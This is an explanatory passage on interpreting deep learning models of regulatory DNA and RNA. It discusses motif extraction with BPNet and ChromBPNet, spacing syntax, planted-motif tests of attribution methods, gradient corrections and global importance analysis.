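Here c is the base's contribution to the output at one position on one strand, p is the share of reads that BPNet predicts there, and the sum covers all positions and both strands. If a base contributes 2 where BPNet predicts 90% of a strand's reads and −1 where it predicts the other 10%, that strand adds 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 to the base's score. The motifs therefore mostly describe what shapes the peaks of the profile. The reference input was all zeros, chosen because it gave the scores that correlated best with in silico mutagenesis.

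### From 51 motifs to 11

TF-MoDISco found 51 motifs, of which 18 were unusually long. Their letter-frequency matrices covered more than 40 positions and contained 30 to 100 bits of information. A position that always has the same letter contains 2 bits, so 100 bits equals 50 fixed letters in a row, which is more than any transcription factor needs. More than 80% of these long motifs overlapped known repeat elements, mostly the remains of viruses that had copied themselves into the genome many times.

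The other 33 all looked like binding motifs, but many were slight variants of one another. Avsec and colleagues grouped them by similarity, inspected the groups by hand and kept 11, generally choosing the most abundant version for the most relevant protein. The 11 include motifs for Zic3 and Esrrb, two proteins they had not measured when they trained the network. In further ChIP-nexus experiments, they found a strong Zic3 footprint at the Zic3 motifs and a more diffuse Esrrb signal at the Esrrb motifs.

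To find where the motifs occur, a program slid each CWM along the contribution scores of every region. It accepted a match if the scores resembled the CWM, were large enough in total, and came from a sequence that fit the motif's PWM better than it fit the background. This gave 241,005 motif instances, and about half of the regions had three or more.

Cutting the list from 33 motifs to 11 makes it easier to read, but nobody tested whether the network treats the discarded variants differently. The map also can't be reproduced from the 11 motifs alone, because the program needs the network's contribution scores for each new sequence. UNRAVEL's rules for film reviews had the same limitation.

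### Where letter frequencies and contributions disagree

One of the long motifs comes from the viral repeat RLTR9E. Its frequency matrix is a long run of nearly fixed letters, because every copy descends from the same virus. The CWMs have high scores in only a few short stretches, which differ between the proteins, and the rest of the repeat contributes little.

The CWM has small peaks for A and T at regular intervals on either side of the main Nanog motif, while the frequency matrix shows no such pattern. These letters raise the predicted binding of Nanog when they are present, even though they are not unusually common there.

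MEME and HOMER are two standard programs that search for sequences occurring more often than expected. On chromosomes left out of training, more of BPNet's top-ranked motif instances had a ChIP-nexus footprint than did those from MEME or HOMER, especially for the short Nanog motif. BPNet had an advantage in this test because it was trained to predict ChIP-nexus footprints. A second test used independent data on DNA accessibility in cells that had lost Oct4 or Sox2. The regions where accessibility changed also contained more of BPNet's top-ranked instances than of those from MEME or HOMER.

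Both tests compare a whole network with simple letter matching, so they don't show that a CWM used alone is a better motif than a PWM. A later study of the same cells, *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (Weilert, Brennan and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that most of the benefit comes from context. It examined the 5,000 best PWM matches to the combined Oct4–Sox2 motif that its network-based method had not mapped, and the ChIP-nexus data showed almost no specific binding at these sites.

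### Spacing experiments on the trained network

A list of motifs says nothing about how they work together. To study this, Avsec and colleagues put motif A at the centre of 128 random sequences, added motif B at a chosen distance, and averaged the predicted height of A's footprint. They repeated this with A alone, with B alone and with neither, and calculated

effect of B on A = (h_AB − (h_B − h_∅)) / h_A

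The subtraction removes the signal that B alone produces at A's position. For example, if the heights were 22 with both motifs, 10 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 1 with neither, the effect would be (22 − (3 − 1))/10 = 2, so B would double the binding at A.

| Motif added | Binding measured | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nanog | Nanog at a second Nanog motif | Strong at short distances, rising and falling periodically |
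| Sox2 | Nanog | Strongest within 35 bases, periodic, weaker but present further away |
| Nanog | Sox2 | No increase |
| Oct4–Sox2 | Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 | Strong for Sox2 and Nanog, weaker for Klf4, extending to about 150 bases |
| Sox2, Nanog or Klf4 | Oct4 at the Oct4–Sox2 motif | Little change |

Random sequences are unfamiliar input for a network trained on a genome, so the researchers also replaced motifs in real genomic sequences with random letters. The effects were smaller but depended on distance and direction in much the same way. They may have been smaller because natural motifs are often weaker than the ideal versions, or because other motifs nearby compensate for a lost one.

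Counting distances between motifs in the genome would have given a different result, because 83% of the most common 1% of distances between motif pairs came from old viral sequences. The spacing in these sequences is fixed because the copies share an ancestor, so it is poor evidence that the proteins need that spacing. The effects in the table instead change gradually with distance, a pattern Avsec and colleagues call soft syntax.

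Contribution scores around Nanog motifs rise and fall every 10.5 ± 0.3 bases, which is about one turn of the DNA helix. A plausible physical explanation is that motifs separated by whole turns face the same side of the molecule. The distances between mapped Nanog motifs show the same period, but this evidence is partly circular, because motifs with high contribution scores are more likely to be mapped and those scores may depend on spacing. The measured ChIP-nexus signal provides better evidence, since it is higher on average when two Nanog motifs are at one of the preferred distances. A BPNet with a single convolutional layer did not learn the pattern, presumably because it could not combine information from positions far enough apart.

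The cause of this spacing is still unknown. Nanog might touch a partner protein on the same side of the helix, or it might bind the exposed side of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, the protein spool that packages DNA. The spacing rule describes the network and the binding data well, but it doesn't distinguish between these mechanisms.

### Mutations in living cells

Avsec and colleagues tested the one-way relationship between Sox2 and Nanog in one region of the mouse genome, where the two motifs are about 120 bases apart. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two letters in one motif or the other, and grew three independent cell lines for each mutation.

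| Motif changed | Original | Edited | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | CCTTTGTTCC | CCTAGGTTCC | Footprint lost | Almost lost near the mutation, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | CTGATGGCT | CGGCTGGCT | No noticeable change | Footprint lost, nearby periodic binding reduced |

BPNet had predicted all four outcomes. The asymmetry is the most persuasive result, because almost any account of binding would predict that damaging a motif removes its own footprint. But the experiment covered only one region, which the researchers chose because it had both motifs and periodic Nanog binding.

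Weilert and colleagues also found a weak Oct4–Sox2 motif between the two edited sites, which differs from the ideal sequence at five of its 15 positions. Changing two of its letters significantly reduced accessibility around it, though by a slightly different amount than predicted. An explanation of this region based only on its Sox2 and Nanog motifs is therefore incomplete, even though its predictions about those two motifs were correct.

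To map such weak motifs, Weilert and colleagues dropped the 2021 requirement that the letters fit the PWM better than the background. A motif map thus depends on the match threshold, and a strict one can exclude sites that affect the cell.

### How much the motif list loses

To estimate how much information the mapped motif instances left out, Avsec and colleagues predicted how much each region's accessibility changed when cells lost Oct4 or Sox2. One linear model used the output of BPNet's last convolutional layer as input, and another used the motif instances. The first model predicted the changes better, so the layer contained useful information that the motif instances lacked, at least in a form that a linear model could use.

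They attribute the gap to effects beyond the simple addition of motifs. Those effects probably explain part of it, but the layer could also carry information about the discarded variants, weak sites that the map missed, or the general composition of the DNA. The comparison also measures success on laboratory data, not fidelity to BPNet.

Weilert and colleagues came closer to measuring fidelity by dividing a network's predicted accessibility into three parts. They first replaced every mapped motif in a region with random letters, which gave a baseline. They then restored one motif at a time and added up the separate increases. Whatever remained of the original prediction, they attributed to cooperation between motifs:

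cooperation = original prediction − baseline − sum of separate increases

Suppose the baseline is 100 reads, two motifs each add 50 on their own, and the model predicts 400 for the intact sequence. Cooperation then accounts for the remaining 200 reads (400 − 100 − 2 × 50). In the real regions, cooperation made up the largest part of the predicted reads, and it grew steeply with the number of motifs.

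Some of that growth could come from the choice of scale. If each motif multiplies a baseline of 100 reads by 1.5, independently of the others, five motifs give about 759 reads. Adding their separate increases to the baseline gives only 350, so on an additive scale more than half of the total would count as cooperation. A list with one multiplier per motif would describe such a network perfectly and be just as easy to read. But such a list would not be enough for the real network, because the cooperation between two motifs also depends on the distance between them.

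Another mouse enhancer has two identical Sox2 motifs, CCCTTTGTC, about 100 bases apart. Any motif list has one entry for both, so it leaves out the difference in their effects. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (Weilert, Brennan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that changing two letters in the copy closer to other motifs reduced accessibility more than threefold, while the same change in the more isolated copy had only a slight effect. The network had predicted which copy would matter more, although not the exact sizes of the effects.

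### Enzyme preferences that look like motifs

ChromBPNet applies the BPNet design to chromatin accessibility, with 512 filters per layer instead of 64. Its training data come from ATAC-seq and DNase-seq, which use enzymes to cut DNA wherever it is accessible. These enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others, so a network trained on the cuts learns that preference along with the sequence patterns that affect accessibility.

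The *ChromBPNet* paper first reports results without a correction, in the human cell line K562. Attribution scores for the total number of ATAC-seq reads produced familiar motifs, including those of CTCF and SP1. Scores for the shape of the profile produced several motifs that matched no known transcription factor. The most prominent resembled the preferred sequence of Tn5, the enzyme used in ATAC-seq. These motifs probably reflected what the network had learned, but they would have misled anyone who took them for binding sites.

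ChromBPNet uses two networks to remove the enzyme's preference. The researchers train a small one on regions with few cuts and little sign of protein binding, so that it learns mainly that preference. They then freeze its weights and train a larger network to explain what the small one can't. To interpret the model, they disconnect the small network and compute attribution scores from the large one.

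This correction works only if the small network has not learned real binding motifs, because any it had learned would be removed too. The researchers checked by running TF-MoDISco on the small network and found patterns of enzyme preference but no known binding motifs. The check can't rule out that the network learned an unknown motif that resembles neither enzyme preference nor a known motif.

In another cell line, GM12878, the correction eliminated the Tn5 motifs from the profile scores. In a further test, the researchers inserted the motif of GATA1, a protein from a family that these cells don't produce, into random sequences. The uncorrected predictions showed a footprint identical to the one from the small network alone, while the corrected predictions showed no footprint.

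The correction also brought the two laboratory techniques into closer agreement. The measured ATAC-seq and DNase-seq profiles in K562 differed by 0.81 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical profiles. The networks' uncorrected predictions differed by only 0.58 because the networks smooth out sparse data. Correcting the predictions for enzyme preferences reduced the difference further, to 0.26.

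McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) applied a similar separation to nucleosomes in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*. According to the Stowers Institute's *A clearer view of what AI learns from DNA* (2026), the separation revealed previously hidden sequence features linked to nucleosome positions.

### Motif lists for whole cell types

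With the correction in place, the ChromBPNet researchers compiled one motif list for each of five human cell lines: 41 motifs for H1-hESC, 47 each for IMR90 and K562, 51 for GM12878 and 60 for HepG2. Before they merged similar motifs, the separate runs had produced 26 to 47 motifs from the total-count scores and 49 to 114 from the profile scores. They counted only motifs with more than 100 seqlets. The lists are short partly because of the merging and this cutoff, although other studies had also suggested that relatively few transcription factors control accessibility.

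Some entries are composite motifs, in which two proteins' motifs occur in a fixed arrangement. One in IMR90 combines the FOS and TEAD motifs. When it was inserted into random sequences, the model predicted a stronger footprint than the sum of the footprints for the two separate motifs, and changing the spacing or orientation removed the extra effect. Composite motifs therefore show one kind of cooperation in a readable form, but each fixed arrangement needs its own entry.

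The lists have grown as researchers have covered more cell types. Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, trained 945 ChromBPNet models, five for each of 189 human fetal cell types, and merged the results into 508 motifs. More than half are composites, and 38 resemble nothing in existing databases. Only 15 of the 508 reduce predicted accessibility. The study found both hard rules, which require exact spacing and orientation, and soft rules like those for Nanog. The list is probably too long to read through as a summary, but it can be used to look up individual motifs.

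### Stability across retrained models

Retraining a network on different data can change its weights and therefore the motifs that TF-MoDISco extracts. Avsec and colleagues trained five BPNet models on different subsets of their regions and report that the motifs were robust overall. The spacing effects and Nanog's periodicity also reappeared in all five models. The ChromBPNet researchers reduced one dataset from 572 million reads to as few as 5 million and retrained the network at each read count. The network recovered motif instances about equally well down to 25 million reads. Below that, recovery fell most for the rarest motifs.

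The motif for Oct4 binding alone was less stable. Avsec and colleagues had reported it in 2021 as separate from the combined Oct4–Sox2 motif. When Weilert and colleagues retrained both kinds of network on 154,827 regions from the same cell type, they did not find it consistently across models trained on different parts of the genome. It had only 132 mapped instances, many in viral repeats, and Oct4's measured footprints there were poor, so they excluded it from further analysis.

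The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The later one used a newer version of TF-MoDISco, a slightly different network, and attribution scores for total counts instead of profile shape. It is therefore unclear whether the networks no longer used the motif or the extraction missed it. In either case, a researcher who trained only one model could have listed the Oct4 motif beside the Oct4–Sox2 motif with no sign that the Oct4 motif was less reliable.

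The network that predicted accessibility missed Nanog's motif for a different reason. The network that predicted protein binding learned the motif using the same regions, so the omission probably reflects a real difference between the two tasks. Removing Nanog from the cells has relatively little effect on accessibility.

Checking whether the same motifs reappear when a network is retrained can reveal accidents of training, but it can't detect a consistent error in the data. Networks trained on uncorrected ATAC-seq profiles should learn Tn5's sequence preference each time, so the resulting false motifs could pass this test more easily than a rare binding motif.

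## Planted patterns: testing attributions against a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of the patterns that matter in real DNA, so researchers often test attribution scores on artificial data. They insert known motifs into random sequences according to a rule that fixes each sequence's label, train a network to predict the labels, and check whether the attribution scores are high at the inserted motifs. A low score at a motif can be correct, because the network may have learned a different rule.

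### Generating the data

*inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates the first steps. The program draws background letters at chosen frequencies or samples them from a model fitted to real DNA. For each insertion, it samples a string from the motif's table of letter frequencies and places it at a fixed or random position. It also saves the position of every insertion, so researchers know where the motifs are.

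The labelling rule needs care because a network can use any difference between the classes to tell them apart. In *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (2026), each positive sequence contains three pairs of motifs, and the motifs in each pair are 8 to 15 bases apart. Each negative sequence contains one to three motifs from the same pool, at least 40 bases apart. The aim is to test whether a method can find the pairs, but a network could separate the classes by counting motifs, since positives have six and negatives have at most three.

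In *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) designed a test that a network could not pass by counting motifs. A third of their 60,000 sequences had one or two copies of the ELF1 motif, a third had one or two of the SIX5 motif, and a third had both motifs. Only the last group was positive. They also scattered two irrelevant motifs across all three groups. Their network classified every held-out sequence correctly, which they took as evidence that it had learned the interaction between ELF1 and SIX5.

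The perfect score shows that the output depends on both motifs. But the network could have added one point for ELF1 and one for SIX5, then checked whether the total exceeded 1.5, with no interaction between the motifs before that final threshold. The ELF1 motif was also the same string every time, so the network may have used only some of its letters. Attribution scores that left out the other letters would then be faithful to the network but incomplete when compared with the answer key.

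Networks can also learn motif interactions that are not in the data. In *Look at the Loss*, Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) designed a simulated dataset to study how readily this happens.

### The REST experiment

In *BaGGLS*, Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution scores can reveal that two motifs work together. They planted the REST protein's motif, which has two halves in a fixed order with fixed spacing, and trained five small convolutional networks on 35,000 sequences of 500 bases each. The networks reached an average AUC of 0.91, so they had not learned the task perfectly.

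Lemanczyk and colleagues then generated 45 test sets of 2,000 sequences each and computed integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. A program called FIMO marked every stretch that matched one of 755 human motifs from JASPAR. At the threshold they used, a search of both strands should give about 75 chance matches per sequence. They accepted this noise to test whether their method could cope with it.

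Each matched motif gets the average absolute attribution over its letters, scaled so that the scores in a sequence add up to 1. A pair of motifs gets the product of its two scores. If the halves of REST score 0.3 and 0.2 and a chance match scores 0.05, the true pair scores 0.06, and the first half paired with the chance match scores 0.015. A regression then predicts the sequence's class from the single scores m and the pair scores:

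P(positive) = Φ( β₀ + Σ βₗ mₗ + Σ βₗₖ mₗ mₖ )

Φ is a curve that converts any number into a probability. The 755 motifs can form 284,635 pairs, but the researchers removed the rare ones, which left 745. With 1,500 coefficients and only 2,000 sequences, an ordinary regression would fit a lot of noise, so BaGGLS pulls most coefficients towards zero. Part of this pull is specific to each motif and applies to every term that includes it, so if a motif looks irrelevant, the coefficients of all its pairs shrink too.

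| Term | Runs in which it was among the top 20 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves together | 82.7% | 4 |
| First half | 68.4% | 15 |
| Second half | 76.6% | 14 |

A random ranking of 1,500 terms would put the true pair in the top 20 only 1.3% of the time, so the result is far better than chance. However, the pair score has no information about order or spacing, so the method recovered only the part of the planted rule that says the two halves matter together.

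It is unclear why 17% of runs missed the pair. The network might not have learned it, integrated gradients might have missed it, FIMO might not have matched it, or the regression might have ranked it too low. In a separate simulation without DNA or networks, the regression always ranked the true interaction in the top 20, which suggests that most failures came from the earlier steps, although that simulation had at most 211 terms. As Lemanczyk and colleagues point out, BaGGLS can't recover anything the network did not learn.

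Recovery rates also need a chance level when they measure overlap with a motif. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, give the expected overlap of a randomly placed window with a motif of L letters in a sequence of N letters:

chance overlap = L / (N − L + 1)

A window of L letters can start at N − L + 1 positions in a sequence of N letters. Its overlaps with a motif of the same length, measured as fractions of the motif, add up to L over these positions, so the chance level is L/(N − L + 1). Across 268 proteins, this level ranges from 0.0118 for a motif of 6 letters to 0.0427 for one of 21, both in a sequence of 512. The difference hardly matters if a method recovers half of each motif, but it matters a lot if recovery is close to zero. When Han and Kim corrected a published comparison of five proteins, one that had counted as a failure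 came second, ahead of one of the two positive controls.

### A network built by hand

One way to know exactly what a network uses is to build it by hand. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) does this to test a method called CUTTIE. The simulation has 32 random motifs of eight letters, and each has a 30% chance of appearing in any given sequence. Half of them affect four measured responses. The network has one filter per motif, and the researchers decided which filters its outputs would use:

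| | Network uses the filter | Network ignores the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Motif affects the responses | 8 filters | 8 filters |
| Motif has no effect | 8 filters (shortcuts) | 8 filters |

CUTTIE tests whether a group of filters helps predict the responses beyond what the other filters provide. It first arranges the filters in a tree, with similar ones close together. It then tests the whole layer, followed by smaller and smaller groups, and continues only inside groups that pass. Smaller groups face stricter thresholds. With 32 filters, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a group of eight and about 0.0016 for a single filter. This procedure is designed to keep the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less.

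The method can score filters by activation or relevance. A filter's activation is its strongest match anywhere in the sequence. Its relevance is the share of the output that passes through it, calculated by a backward pass similar to LRP. With 2,000 or more sequences, the activation scores identified nearly all of the 16 filters whose motifs affect the responses, and the relevance scores identified the eight of those that the network also uses. False findings stayed close to the 5% target.

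The researchers compared this with choosing the filters with the highest relevance. That ranking included a shortcut in almost every run and found only about half of the correct filters. It failed badly by this measure, but the relevance scores that highlighted the shortcuts were faithful, because the network does use them. CUTTIE excludes shortcuts because it compares the scores with the measured responses. Its list contains the part of the network's behaviour that also holds in the data, so someone who wants to know everything the network relies on would need the shortcuts too.

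CUTTIE also selected 112 of 352 filters in a trained network that predicts DNA accessibility in zebrafish embryos, and many of those matched known motifs in the expected cell types. The correct answer is not known for this network, so the matches are weaker evidence than the simulation results.

### Why attribution scores fail

Even when a network has learned the planted rule, its attribution scores can fail to reflect it. One reason is that training rewards accurate outputs, and an accurate function can still be rough. For example, in the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the second term changes the output by at most 0.01 but makes the slope swing between −9 and 11. Nagai and colleagues warn that such roughness can make gradient scores unstable even when a network predicts held-out data well. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting scores.

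Another problem comes from one-hot encoding. The four entries for a DNA position always add up to 1, so all valid inputs lie on a flat surface, called a simplex. Training data put no constraint on what the network does away from this surface. For example, we could add this term to any network:

10 × (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

The term is zero for every DNA sequence, so the predictions stay exactly the same, but all four gradients at that position rise by 10. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this component by subtracting the average of the four gradients:

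corrected gradient for a letter = its gradient − (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)/4

If the gradients for A, C, G and T are 3, 1, 5 and 3, the corrected values are 0, −2, 2 and 0. The original gradient points about 65° away from the surface. Majdandzic and colleagues found angles above 60° at roughly 5 to 15% of positions in networks trained on planted motifs. For plain gradients, integrated gradients and two other gradient methods, the correction consistently brought the scores closer to the planted motifs. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because it uses only valid sequences.

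The correction can't remove every effect of invalid inputs. The surface also includes mixtures, such as half A and half C, that no real sequence contains. A term like 10 × x_A × x_C is zero for every real letter, but at a position with an A it adds 10 to the gradient for C. Subtracting the average across the four letters still leaves 7.5. Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction but say it can't fix other sources of noise.

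The choice of baseline can hide a pattern altogether. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict people's height from more than half a million genetic variants. They planted 400 artificial variants of four types. An additive variant has an effect proportional to the number of copies a person carries. A dominant one needs only one copy, and a recessive one needs two. Epistatic variants come in pairs and matter only in combination. Reynolds and Pan then measured what share of each type appeared in the top 1% of attribution scores, where a random ranking would find 0.01:

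| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Epistatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The baseline was the most common version of each variant. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, so anyone with the common version of a variant gets a score of zero for it. Only 10 to 14% of people carried a copy of any given dominant variant, so most of the scores in its average were zero, however strongly the network responded to it. SmoothGrad adds noise to the inputs, so they no longer equal the baseline exactly. This is probably why SmoothGrad helped integrated gradients so much and made almost no difference to plain gradients.

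The scores also depend on which number they are calculated for. Many classifiers add up evidence into a total z and convert it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope is p(1 − p). At z = 10 the probability is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.000045, so gradient scores for p are about 22,000 times smaller than those for z. Within one sequence, the letters still rank in the same order. But averaging scores for p over many sequences gives almost no weight to the ones that the network classifies most confidently, which may contain the clearest copies of a motif. For networks that predict a whole profile, Nagai and colleagues describe a tool called PISA that produces a separate attribution map for each output position, which avoids having to choose a single number.

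Correlated inputs are harder to handle. If two motifs nearly always occur together, a network can predict well from either. In one version of the CUTTIE simulation, pairs of useful motifs had a correlation of 0.9. The method found a group within almost every pair at all sample sizes, but it needed at least 2,000 sequences to identify single filters reliably. In another version, some shortcuts co-occurred with real motifs that the network ignored. CUTTIE's relevance test selected these shortcuts because they carried information about the ignored motifs, although they had no effect of their own.

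Real genetic variants have this problem too, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. Reynolds and Pan generated their artificial variants from height, so these had no such neighbours to share the attribution. The perfect result for additive variants is therefore probably too optimistic for real ones.

### Deletion scores for text

Researchers who work with text rarely know the true rule, so they often rely on comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted class's probability when they delete the highest-scoring words. Sufficiency uses the same five cut-offs q, from 1% to 50%, but keeps those words and deletes the rest. If p is the probability that the network gives to its original prediction, then

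sufficiency = average of [ p(full text) − p(only the top q% of words) ]

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The two can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the probability of a positive review is either 0.9 or 0.1, and an explanation marks only the word "superb":

| Rule that the network follows | Fall when "superb" is missing | Fall when only "superb" remains |
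|---|---|---|
| Positive if "superb" or "gripping" appears | 0 | 0 |
| Positive only if both words appear | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under the first rule, the explanation has the worst possible comprehensiveness score and the best possible sufficiency score. Under the second rule, the scores are reversed. In both cases the explanation names only one of the two relevant words, and each score measures a different consequence of leaving out the other word.

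Chan and colleagues compared six such measures by how often they preferred a real attribution method to random scores. They called this rate diagnosticity and estimated it from 8,000 pairs of explanations for each dataset and network. The averages over three datasets were:

| Measure | BERT (%) | Convolutional network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
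| Probability rises as more important words are added | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Word scores correlate with the effects of deletion | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Share of words to delete before the prediction flips | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Prediction flips when the top word is deleted | 8.1 | 10.5 |

The last measure does badly mainly because deleting one word rarely changes a prediction, so most comparisons are ties. The problem with the measure above it is that deleting words may never flip the prediction, however good the explanation is, if the network would give the same answer to an empty text.

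Even the best measures failed to rate the real method above a random one about a quarter of the time. In those cases, the measure may have been wrong, or the attribution may have been no better than random. Chan and colleagues assume that real methods are usually more faithful, which is reasonable on average but doesn't show which explanation is right in a given case. They suggest that future tests use a model simple enough to have a known correct explanation.

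### Checking what the network learned

Planting a word in text can also provide a known answer. Suppose researchers add the made-up word "zorp" to half of a set of film reviews and label those reviews positive, regardless of their content. A network trained on this data will probably rely on the word, and a faithful attribution should then give it the highest score. But the researchers first need to confirm that the network learned the shortcut, which they can do by adding "zorp" to 1,000 new reviews that the network classifies as negative and checking whether the classifications change to positive.

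If 980 predictions change to positive, the word was decisive in those reviews, and an attribution method that ranks it first in only 600 of the 1,000 has missed a decisive word at least 380 times. If only 50 predictions change, the same 600 top rankings would look suspicious because in at least 550 reviews the method gave the highest score to a word that did not change the prediction. The attribution results are the same in both cases, so the test on the network is needed to interpret them.

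The same test works for DNA. Researchers can scramble a planted motif, or insert it into sequences that lack it, and record how the network's output changes:

| | Output changes | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| High attribution at the motif | The score is supported | The score is probably misleading |
| Low attribution at the motif | The attribution missed it | The network may not use the motif |

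It is best to test a motif both by scrambling it in sequences that contain it and by inserting it into sequences that don't. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif, or enough other evidence to saturate the output, scrambling one copy may have no effect even though the network recognises it. Inserting the motif into many random backgrounds, which is called marginalization, avoids most of this problem. Ferenc and colleagues' program can make both edits, and they used it to show how a simple network responded to inserted GATA and TAL motifs.

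Such edits can be hard to interpret in networks trained on natural genomes, because the edited sequences may be unlike the training data. This is less of a concern with planted data, since the same program can generate both the training sequences and the backgrounds for the test.

Comparing several attribution methods on one network takes less work but is a weaker check. In Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 experiment, for example, DeepLIFT found the GATA motif that gradient times input missed, so the network had probably learned it. Thompson and Lehner (2025) simulated more than 1,000 sets of motif rules in *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?* and found that shallow readings of a network and deeper, gradient-based ones recovered different but overlapping sets of motifs. A network may therefore have learned a motif that one method misses.

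Reynolds and Pan's results show how this comparison can help locate a failure. Recovery of recessive variants ranged from 0.01 to 0.24 depending on the method, so the methods must cause part of the loss. For epistatic variants, all the methods recovered 0.20 or 0.21, which suggests that the network had learned only some of the pairs. But all these methods rely on gradients or a similar backward pass, so they could all miss the same pairs even if the network had learned them. A direct test would be to change each variant of a pair alone, then both together, and record the predicted height each time.

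## Inserting patterns into random sequences: global importance analysis and Affinity Distillation

Marginalization can measure how strongly a network responds to a motif, which a list of motifs doesn't show. *Global importance analysis* (Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues, 2021) developed this into a general way to test ideas about what a network has learned. *De novo distillation of thermodynamic affinity from deep learning regulatory sequence models* (Alexandari, Horton and colleagues, 2023) used it to estimate how strongly proteins bind DNA. The 2023 paper also shows how much accuracy is lost when a network's motifs are used in place of the network itself.

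### An average over four backgrounds

The global importance of a pattern is the average change in the network's output when the pattern replaces part of a background sequence:

global importance = (1/N) × Σ [ f(xₙ with the pattern) − f(xₙ) ]

Here f is the network's output, xₙ is the nth background and N is the number of backgrounds. Each difference inside the sum is the pattern's local effect in one background.

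In the toy network, the letters of GATA at positions 2 to 5 earn 4, 2, 1 and 1 points, up to a ceiling of 6. To find the global importance of TA at positions 4 and 5, we can insert it into four invented backgrounds:

| Background | Output before | With TA inserted | Output after | Local effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCCGCG | 0 | CCCTAG | 2 | 2 |
| AGCCGT | 4 | AGCTAT | 6 | 2 |
| TGACCC | 6 | TGATAC | 6 | 0 |
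| CTAGAC | 3 | CTATAC | 4 | 1 |

The global importance is (2 + 2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1.25. The third background contributes 0 because it was already at the ceiling, and the fourth contributes only 1 because it already had the A at position 5.

Four backgrounds give only a rough estimate of the average over all 4,096 possible backgrounds, which is 1.41. The local effects have a standard deviation of about 0.70, so the typical error of an average over N backgrounds is about 0.70/√N. This error is 0.35 for four backgrounds, 0.07 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000.

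Global importance also depends on the kind of background, and using more backgrounds of the same kind does not fix this. For example, TA has no effect in any sequence with G and A at positions 2 and 3, but an average effect of 1.5 in all the others. A figure for global importance is therefore incomplete without the position of the insertion and a description of the backgrounds.

Koo and colleagues compare the method to a randomised trial, because the two versions of each sequence differ only in the pattern. The comparison is fair for the network, since the insertion causes the change in its output. Whether the pattern has the same effect in nature depends on how well the network learned its task.

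### What ResidualBind learned about RNA

Koo and colleagues demonstrated the method on proteins that bind RNA, a close relative of DNA that is usually single-stranded and has the letter U in place of T. Their data came from RNAcompete, a set of 244 laboratory experiments on 207 proteins. The experiments used about 241,000 short RNA sequences, designed so that every possible string of nine letters appears at least 16 times.

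They trained a separate convolutional network, called ResidualBind, for each experiment, using half of the sequences for training and the other half for testing. The average correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for an earlier method based on short strings and 0.35 for one based on weight matrices. But networks of this kind tend to yield much the same motifs as the older methods, so the motifs don't explain why the networks predict better.

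To find out what else the networks had learned, Koo and colleagues inserted patterns into 1,000 synthetic sequences of 41 letters. They made these background sequences in seven ways. For the first three, they drew each letter at the frequency observed at its position, shuffled the letters of real sequences, or shuffled them while preserving the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. For the other four, they ranked the data by measured binding and sampled real sequences from a different quarter each time.

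The first question was how the number of motifs affects the model's output. The protein RBFOX1 binds UGCAUG, but in silico mutagenesis of one sequence with high predicted binding showed several imperfect copies and no perfect one. This suggested that the effects of weak sites add up. Koo and colleagues tested this by inserting one, two and then three copies of either UGCAUG or AGAAUG, which differs from it at two positions. In both cases, each additional copy raised the output by about as much as the one before. The other experiments gave mostly similar results.

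"The same amount" refers to the network's output, which was a logarithm of the binding score. Equal steps in the logarithm are growing steps in the score itself, so training the network on untransformed scores would change the finding that copies are additive. Weilert and colleagues' measure of cooperation between motifs also depends on the scale used.

Two RBFOX1 motifs raised the output less when they were very close together than when they were further apart, which fits the explanation that neighbouring proteins physically get in each other's way.

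RNA can fold back on itself so that two parts of the strand pair into a stem and the letters between them form a loop. The protein VTS1 binds its motif mainly in loops. Koo and colleagues made background sequences in which positions 6 to 16 could pair with positions 23 to 33, then inserted GCUGGC into either the stem or the loop. As a control, they inserted it at the same positions in random RNA. The network's output was highest when the motif was in the loop, although the network had been trained on sequences with no information about folding.

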